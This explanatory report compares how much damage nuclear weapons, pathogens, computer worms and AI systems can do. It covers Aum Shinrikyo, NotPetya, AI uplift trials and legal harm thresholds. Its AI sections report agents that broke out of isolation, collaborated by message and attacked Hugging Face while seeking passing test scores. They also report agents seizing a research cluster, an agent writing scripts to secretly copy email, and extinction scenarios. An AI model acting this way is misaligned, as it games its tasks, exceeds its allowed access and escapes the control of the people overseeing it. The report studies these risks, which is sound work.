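| One missile carrying nerve agent | 60–200 |
| One aircraft carrying nerve agent | 300–8,000, depending on the weather |
| Atomic bomb of about Hiroshima size | 23,000–80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1,900,000 |
| One aircraft carrying anthrax | 130,000–3,000,000, depending on the weather |

Each estimate is a lethal area multiplied by the population density. For the nuclear weapons, the lethal area is where the blast would level wooden or plain brick houses. The smaller bomb's area is 7.8 square kilometres, which gives the 23,000 to 80,000 deaths. For the other weapons, it is the area where at least half of the people would receive a fatal dose. The analysts assumed that the number of survivors inside this area would roughly equal the number of deaths outside it.

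The Office of Technology Assessment called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary", and several favour the attacker. The aircraft delivers its load very efficiently, and nobody in the city has any protection. Weather alone changes the anthrax estimate about sevenfold. With warning, people can protect themselves much more easily against a biological attack than against a nuclear one, and early treatment can save some of those exposed. The table therefore shows what a highly competent attacker might do to an unprepared city. It is useful for estimating the upper limit of the damage, but not for predicting the results of a typical attack.

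These figures also leave out self-copying harm, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. The Office of Technology Assessment found that military planners usually preferred non-contagious agents, because a contagious disease might spread too slowly to affect a battle, infect the attacker's own side, or reach neutral countries and allies. Japan's army used plague and other diseases against Chinese civilians in the Second World War, and thousands of its own troops reportedly fell ill. The Soviet Union nevertheless produced smallpox as a weapon, and the Office warned that terrorists might not care whether a disease infected them too.

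Natural pandemics give a better idea of the most harm a contagious agent could do. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. An engineered pathogen could in principle be worse, but nobody has shown how lethal and contagious a single organism could be at once, so any estimate above the natural record is partly a guess.

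### Aum Shinrikyo

No private group is known to have tried harder to make biological weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to bring on the apocalypse. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that the cult had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide and one of its leaders put its net worth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion. It ran restaurants and a computer business and recruited many young scientists and engineers.

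Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

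The cult tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1995. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on a different cult, counts ten failed attempts. There is no evidence that any of them killed or injured anyone, and several cult members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful organism, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had.

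Aum killed with the nerve agent sarin instead, releasing it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, where it killed eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. The cult killed 27 people in all, including those it murdered by ordinary means (ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*). That total is far below the 1993 comparison's lowest figure for a single missile of nerve agent, and thousands of times below its lowest figure for anthrax.

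The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million, compared with about $200 million for the cheapest openly built programme to produce one nuclear bomb a year. If the cult leader's estimate was right, Aum's wealth was about 150 times the $10 million figure, so it evidently did not lack money.

One case isn't enough to conclude that biological terrorism is always this hard. Aum's members were often careless, had short attention spans and pursued science-fiction weapons, including an earthquake machine. Bleek attributes their failure as much to this bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and thinks a future group might be more competent. He also notes that they kept trying despite repeated failures.

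### Why practice counts as an input

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, thought its biologists lacked practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He believed a trained chemist could come closer to following a recipe. Researchers call such hands-on skill tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a task and find hard to write down.

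Not everyone accepts the contrast with chemistry. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on synthetic biology, cites scholars who think tacit knowledge matters in all scientific work. One of them, Collins, argues that people need it even to use a bread machine that comes with instructions. If these scholars are right, making chemical weapons also takes practice, though Aum's record suggests it takes less than making biological ones.

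Small differences in skill at each step greatly change the chance of finishing a long project. If a project has ten steps and all must succeed, someone who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of finishing, while someone who gets each right 70 per cent of the time has a 3 per cent chance. A beginner can try again, but only after noticing which step went wrong. Aum's members kept producing material without establishing that it was harmful.

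Practice also takes years, and a secretive group can't easily buy it. It is therefore a scarce input, like plutonium, although inspectors can't weigh it or lock it up. Advice from an AI system may replace some of this practice.

An expert who already has access to a dangerous organism needs far less help. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes this as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. Investigators concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had acted alone, using material from his workplace, though he died before any trial and some scientists doubted the evidence. If the investigators were right, one insider killed more people with a biological weapon than a cult with thousands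 of members did.

Self-spreading software is easier to develop by trial and error than an engineered pathogen. A programmer can test a worm on a few private computers, see within seconds whether it works, and start again at no cost. Once it works, people without the skill to write it can copy and release it.

### Slammer, NotPetya and CrowdStrike

The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. An earlier worm, Code Red, infected more machines (over 359,000) in 2001, but the number infected took 37 minutes to double. Slammer's traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle, even though its unknown author had not programmed it to damage anything.

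Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, but owners who had not installed it had almost no time to do so once the worm was loose. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that people cannot react fast enough to such a worm, so defences have to work automatically. Engineers have since designed network equipment that can cut off an infected machine after fewer than ten suspicious probes.

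NotPetya was self-spreading software built to destroy data. In June 2017, according to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread through company networks to other countries, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, so self-spreading software, like a contagious disease, can harm the country that released it.

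After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It recovered a vital part of its network from a single surviving copy in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Patching helped less than it would have against Slammer, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to enter fully updated computers.

The worst recent failure of this kind was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

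The faulty update did not copy itself but went out from CrowdStrike's own servers, through the kind of channel that normally delivers security updates. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, though technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Like the worms, it turned one small act into simultaneous failures on computers around the world, because they all ran the same software. It reached over a hundred times as many machines as Slammer is known to have infected.

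### The worst plausible worm

A year after Slammer, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute estimated how much damage a worm could do to the United States, to work out how much was worth spending on defence. In *A Worst-Case Worm*, they imagined a well-resourced attacker, such as a state, exploiting unpatched flaws in widely used Windows services to destroy data and equipment.

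Their calculation multiplies the number of infected machines by the average cost of repairs, lost data and lost work on each. Damage of $1,000 on each of fifty million machines, for instance, would come to $50 billion, roughly the total they reached. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, called the calculation crude. In such a model the damage is proportional to the number of machines, so the estimate needs revising as more of the economy runs on computers.

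The estimate covers only direct costs. A 2023 insurance scenario from Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies includes the wider economic losses. In it, hackers disrupt a major payments system, and the world loses $3.5 trillion of output over five years, or about 0.6 per cent of what it would otherwise have produced.

That is 70 times Weaver and Paxson's figure, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the two figures cover. In 2023 prices, their $50 billion estimate for the United States is worth about $80 billion, and the American share of the Lloyd's loss is about $1.1 trillion, or about 14 times as much. The Lloyd's scenario also involves an attack on one crucial system instead of millions of ordinary computers. NotPetya, the costliest real example, did about one three-hundredth as much damage as the Lloyd's scenario, so the upper estimate for software depends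 heavily on knock-on losses that nobody has yet observed on this scale.

### The five measures

| Measure | Engineered pathogens | Self-spreading software |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per act | Five deaths in the 2001 letters; potentially millions in a pandemic | More than $10 billion from NotPetya; potentially trillions, with deaths mostly indirect |
| Smallest sufficient group | One expert insider for a small attack; unknown for a pandemic | One person for a disruptive worm; probably a skilled team for the worst case |
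| Cost and scarce inputs | Cheap equipment by military standards; practice and a suitable organism are scarce | Ordinary computers; skill and knowledge of an unpatched flaw are scarce |
| Number of holders | Unknown, but many more people have relevant training than could cause a pandemic | Many programmers for a simple worm; far fewer for a destructive one |
| Time to damage against time to respond | Weeks or months to spread; usually many months to develop and supply a vaccine | Minutes or hours to spread; days or weeks to repair |

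Both technologies have a concentrated effect, since one release can set off most of the harm they are capable of. For pathogens, this is a judgement about the worst case, supported by natural pandemics but not by any terrorist attack so far. The evidence for software is stronger if we measure harm in money. NotPetya cost more than rebuilding many towns would, but no worm has killed close to as many people as live in a town.

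More people possess self-spreading software than nuclear weapons. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that infected perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. NotPetya used a tool developed by the US National Security Agency, which unknown hackers had published online about ten weeks earlier. Anyone who downloaded the tool had a copy as good as the agency's, and the agency still had its own, whereas a thief who stole a warhead would gain only one weapon and the government would lose it.

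Probably far fewer people have the means to start a pandemic than to write a worm. But those means are harder to confine to governments than nuclear weapons are, because the training and equipment have so many peaceful uses. Both technologies are therefore more widely available than nuclear weapons and less widely available than matches. Neither has reached the extreme case in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, where almost anyone could cause mass destruction.

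### What can replace material controls

Nuclear inspectors can weigh fissile material and look for the distinctive facilities that make it. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment found that almost all the equipment for making biological agents also has civilian uses. Production sites can be small, and a government can disguise an offensive programme as defensive research. The government may not need a stockpile, since it could produce the agent shortly before using it.

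Accounting by weight is nearly useless for pathogens and computer worms because they can be copied. A thief who steals a kilogram of plutonium has too little for a simple bomb and can't make it multiply, but a microscopic sample of a pathogen can grow into any amount. A computer worm weighs nothing, and its owner can send a copy abroad in a second while keeping the original.

Governments can still control some inputs to biology. They can restrict access to listed pathogens, check the people who handle them, and encourage DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. Such measures can deter people even if they don't stop them. Aum's members avoided legitimate suppliers because they feared that the police could trace a purchase, which made their work harder. But checks on outsiders do little against an insider such as the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, who already had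 permission to handle anthrax.

States need different treatment because they can train their own experts and build their own laboratories. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that in the long run the most effective measure is to convince governments they are better off without such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans them, but it has no inspectors because negotiations over a verification system collapsed in 2001. Its members rely instead on intelligence, voluntary declarations and the fear of being caught.

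Since controls on supply will sometimes fail, defenders also have to limit the spread. For diseases, this means detecting outbreaks early, stocking protective equipment, and being able to isolate cases and make vaccines quickly. Covid-19 vaccines were developed remarkably fast, but the first approval of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country still came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That is enough time for more than a hundred doublings at one every three days, and a disease spreading at that rate would run out of people to infect long before then. Masks, isolation and changes in behaviour therefore have to slow the disease until a vaccine is available.

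Companies can limit the damage from worms by installing patches promptly, dividing their networks into separate sections, and keeping backups offline. Using different kinds of software also reduces the number of machines that one flaw can expose, though it costs more to maintain. Sending each update to a few machines first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its failure, gives engineers a chance to catch a fault before it spreads, but it also leaves the remaining machines unpatched for longer, which gives a worm more targets.

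## How much damage can AI systems do, and how fast?

AI can contribute to harm in three ways. It can help a person who wants to do harm. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do damage themselves, even if nobody asked them to. And an organisation can depend on an AI system that then fails. Researchers have run experiments on the first two, and in July 2026 a group of agents broke into a real company. There is much less evidence on the third. No AI disaster has yet killed large numbers of people, so estimates of the worst case are still based on scenarios.

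### Help for people who want to do harm

Uplift is how much a technology raises a person's chance of completing a task. Developers often use written questions to test what an AI system knows, but Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. An uplift trial tests whether AI helps people do the work. Researchers set volunteers the same harmless task, give AI to a randomly chosen half, and count how many in each group finish. The group without AI can still search the internet, since a real attacker could. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be similar in skill and patience, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

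*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted a series of tasks that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. Seventy-seven participants could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off, and 76 had only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

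Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 17 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with AI hindering beginners and with AI more than doubling their chances of success.

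The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial progress is more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Growing cells was one of the core tasks, and 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose the analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

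Participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, which a beginner would struggle to notice. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

The trial could overstate the risk because participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. It could also understate the risk because they had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study the tasks between sessions and, above all, because the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the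 most advanced systems.

A year later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. In their June system card, a report on its own safety tests, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of "CB-2", which concerns new ones, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the next version also has two forms, with extra restrictions on biology and hacking in the one for general use.

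Anthropic's conclusion is consistent with the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured what 2025 models did for beginners, while Anthropic judged what a 2026 model could do for people with money and, presumably, trained staff. Experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help them far more. Aum Shinrikyo, which had wealth and science graduates, was closer to the people Anthropic had in mind than to a group of undergraduates. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with models from 2026, so we don't know whether more than one beginner in fifteen would complete the core tasks with the newest systems.

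### Agents in simulated attacks

Researchers can test hacking more directly than biology, because an agent can attempt the whole attack on a private copy of a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's new model as a step up from its predecessors. The model was the first to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

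In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to solve a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of this size in favour of the newer one nearly one time in five. But the second simulation was also solved for the first time, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

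The results show that agents have become reliable over long sequences of steps. If every step were equally hard and the outcomes were independent, an agent that finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts would succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time, and one that finished in six of ten would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate at each step therefore roughly doubles the chance of completing the attack. The same arithmetic applies to a human team, but a human team cannot instantly start ten more attempts.

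The simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. In a real company, someone might notice an intruder partway through an attack and cut off its access. The tests are good evidence of what agents could do to a poorly defended network, but weaker evidence of what they could do to a bank or power company. Attackers can choose their targets, though, and many real networks are poorly defended.

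### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 carried out much of the attack. They were looking for ways to get a passing score, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

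The most detailed count is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents began exchanging messages on the evening of 8 July, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

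These figures are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also accessed passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported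 no effect on its own customers.

The direct damage was small. Nobody died, and the known losses were mainly private data and the work of investigating and repairing the systems. The damage could have been larger, because many developers download models from Hugging Face. If the agents had altered popular files, the harm could have spread to those developers, much as NotPetya spread through an update to accounting software.

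Responses were slow compared with the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and the company connected the alert to Hugging Face a day later. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The staff on duty traced it to agents in a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The delay came more from people not understanding what the monitoring had found than from a lack of monitoring, so faster alarms alone would not have fixed it.

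The incident also makes leverage harder to measure. No person decided to attack Hugging Face, so in a sense the smallest sufficient group had no members. But people did choose to run the tests, so it is more useful to count how many people an organisation needs to start something that could end this way, and at OpenAI an ordinary research team was enough.

### Later incidents and a warning

Agents outside OpenAI have behaved similarly. In October 2026, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Their operators had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports 36,411 requests to a test page in three hours, or more than three a second. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not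 confirm this.

David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that AI agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes, and that the company noticed only after about four and a half hours. If he is right, detection took about 19 times as long as the attack. However, Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified his account, and the company remains unnamed.

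Some incidents cause no damage. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same month, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Even if the court accepts that number, a count of incidents is a poor measure of damage because it counts a script that never ran the same as a break-in.

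In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. That is more than ten times the cost of NotPetya, but well below the $3.5 trillion in the Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a payments system.

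Amodei competes with OpenAI and has argued for slowing the whole industry, and he offered a forecast rather than a measurement. Still, there is good reason to think agents could do more damage than a worm, because they can look for new flaws while a worm is limited to those it was written to use. Unlike worms, though, the most capable models need powerful specialised computers, so they can't run on every laptop they break into. The operator can switch the agents off if it finds out in time and still controls those computers. OpenAI's loss of a research cluster shows why keeping that control matters.

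### When AI that people depend on fails

An AI system can also cause harm by giving wrong results or by stopping. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count is evidence that such accidents happen, but it doesn't show how serious they were or how many agents worked without trouble. Cyera also sells protection against these failures.

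Banks are a better example of how much could depend on AI. All the major American banks now use AI agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. After the Hugging Face attack, several banks restricted what their agents can access and how long they can run. Some are also preparing backup plans in case they have to shut down an agent. No bank had suffered a similar incident by late November.

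People can be too quick to blame AI when systems fail. That month, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase all had failures, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary explanations for three of the failures: a router installation at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan, and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

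The worst case depends on how many organisations rely on the same system. Suppose 100 banks each use a different AI system, and each system fails on one day in 100. On an average day one bank is disrupted, and its customers can go elsewhere. If all 100 banks use the same system, they are all disrupted on the same day. The average is still one disrupted bank a day, but the day the system fails is 100 times as bad as a day with one disrupted bank, if each disruption does the same damage. It is probably worse than that, because customers have nowhere else to go.

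The damage also depends on how quickly people can manage without the AI. If 1,000 companies each lose $1 million an hour, a ten-hour failure costs $10 billion, and a backup that takes over after one hour would save $9 billion of that. Backups get harder to maintain as dependence grows, because staff who no longer do a job by hand forget how. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was an accident in one shared piece of software, and it caused billions of dollars of losses. No failure of an AI system is known to have caused losses near that size, so for now we can only infer how large this risk is.

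### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025, three researchers at RAND tried to work out whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

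| Threat | What AI would need to do | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gain the ability to launch the world's more than 12,000 warheads | A cataclysm, but some people would probably survive |
| Pathogens | Have extremely lethal pathogens made and spread worldwide, then kill the communities that isolate themselves | A plausible route to extinction, but immensely difficult |
| Climate manipulation | Have a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases made without international monitors stopping it | Could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, but immensely difficult |

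Human extinction is hard to cause mainly because killing nearly everyone is not enough. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 of today's roughly 8.2 billion people, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent, including people on remote islands and those who isolated themselves at the first reports.

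Heating the climate enough to leave people nowhere to live would require an enormous quantity of greenhouse gas. RAND thinks carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Stronger gases exist and last for hundreds or thousands of years, but making 300 million tonnes of them would take 300 factories ten years, if each could make 100,000 tonnes a year. Someone would have to build, supply and staff the factories, and hide their purpose from inspectors.

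RAND concluded that in every scenario it studied, an AI would need four abilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep working after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident, but that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

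Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control of society would face none of these difficulties. It could order some people to kill others, or have weapons made under a false pretext. It would also have no need to hurry, and isolated survivors matter much less if the AI can spend centuries looking for them. The two sides disagree mostly because RAND studied an AI that has to kill people who can still resist, while the critics assume that resistance has already failed. The critics still have to show how an AI would gain control of society, which may be the hardest step.

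RAND's findings are also consistent with AI being able to do very great damage. A war that killed five billion people would be the worst disaster in history without meeting the test for extinction. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarises the report as finding that AI could cause considerable devastation if people gave it that purpose, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In the nuclear case, the weapons would do the killing, so AI could do at least as much damage as the weapons it could get someone to fire. An equally capable system with no access to weapons, laboratories or people it could persuade could do far less. Governments and companies can grant or refuse much of that access.

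### Yardsticks in law and company policy

Governments and companies have had to choose thresholds for harm before scientists settle the worst case. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's before it took effect. OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, whose 2025 version defines the "severe harm" it is meant to prevent.

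| Yardstick | Threshold |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
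| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Ability to help make known or new chemical and biological weapons |
| Training compute in SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations to train the model |

Deaths and dollars are easy to understand, and they put very different accidents on one scale. But a threshold only sorts events into two groups. An attack that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million both count as catastrophic under SB 53, so the law's definition doesn't show how much damage is possible. It also leaves out harm that builds up from many small events. If criminals used AI to defraud a million people of $2,000 each in separate incidents, the losses would total $2 billion, but no incident would come near the threshold.

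California's definition also covers only certain causes. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An AI system that broke down and stopped a thousand hospitals from working would probably not qualify, however many patients died. In the Hugging Face attack, agents acted without supervision and outside their developer's control, but the known damage was far below the threshold. A law based only on realised damage would hardly have covered this attack, which was one of the clearest warnings so far. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by having developers assess risks in advance.

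The thresholds also imply different dollar values for a human life. California's equates $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million each. If we read OpenAI's wording as 2,000 people or $200 billion, the figure is $100 million each. People who agree exactly on what a cyberattack would do could therefore still rate it as serious or minor depending on which threshold they use.

The risk levels that AI companies set mostly describe a system's abilities instead of the damage it could do. OpenAI's framework calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Anthropic's two levels separate known weapons from new ones. These levels are useful because a developer can test for an ability before anyone gets hurt. They don't show how many people would die, since a known disease could kill more than a new poison. The developer also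 defines the levels, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has reached one, so it has a reason to resolve close calls in its own favour.

A developer can estimate training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, before training starts, and an outsider can check it against the computers used. That makes it a reasonable way to choose which models to inspect, but it is a poor measure of possible damage. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and so have the same training compute, yet one has safeguards against dangerous uses that the other lacks. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that requirement halved every eight months, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, and the new model would fall below California's threshold.

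The damage an AI system can do also depends on how much compute it uses after training. AISI plots progress through its 32-step attack against the amount of text a model processes, because an agent that can work for longer may get further. Training compute also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model a developer runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the agents pooled discoveries that no single agent would have made alone.

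## Is AI's leverage as concentrated as that of nuclear weapons?

On present evidence, AI's leverage is less concentrated than that of nuclear weapons. A single leader's decision could start a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. No AI incident has come close to causing that much damage, and the companies with the most capable models keep their lead for months rather than decades. Both could change, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

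In the table, an AI entry is "measured" if somebody observed it in a real incident, "estimated" if it comes from a calculation or forecast, and "disputed" if informed people disagree widely about it.

| Measure | Nuclear weapons | AI | Status of the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per act | Tens of thousands dead from one small bomb; hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, from a large war | Stolen data and repair work at Hugging Face | Measured |
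| | | Hundreds of billions of dollars from a swarm that hijacks computers | Estimated |
| | | Mass death | Disputed |
| Smallest sufficient group | One leader and a few dozen others to launch; a state to build the weapons | One research team, for the Hugging Face attack | Measured |
| | | One person with AI advice, for a pandemic | Disputed |
| Cost and scarce inputs | Billions of dollars and fissile material | Many advanced chips to train a leading model; almost nothing to copy one | Estimated |
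| Number of holders | Nine states | A few companies at first; anyone with suitable computers some months later | Estimated |
| Time to damage against time to respond | 10 to 30 minutes for a missile to arrive; perhaps less than ten to decide | Three days for the Hugging Face break-in; eight before OpenAI's alert | Measured |
| | | Years or decades, for harm that builds up | Disputed |

AI resembles nuclear weapons mainly in the disputed entries. The largest figures for nuclear weapons are also estimates, but a nuclear weapon can clearly destroy a city, while it is unclear whether any AI system could.

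### The case for dispersed harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, a "normal" technology can still have large effects, but a new AI method does little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work, and each stage takes time. Harm from any one advance should therefore appear in different places at different times, so people can correct early mistakes before other hospitals or banks repeat them.

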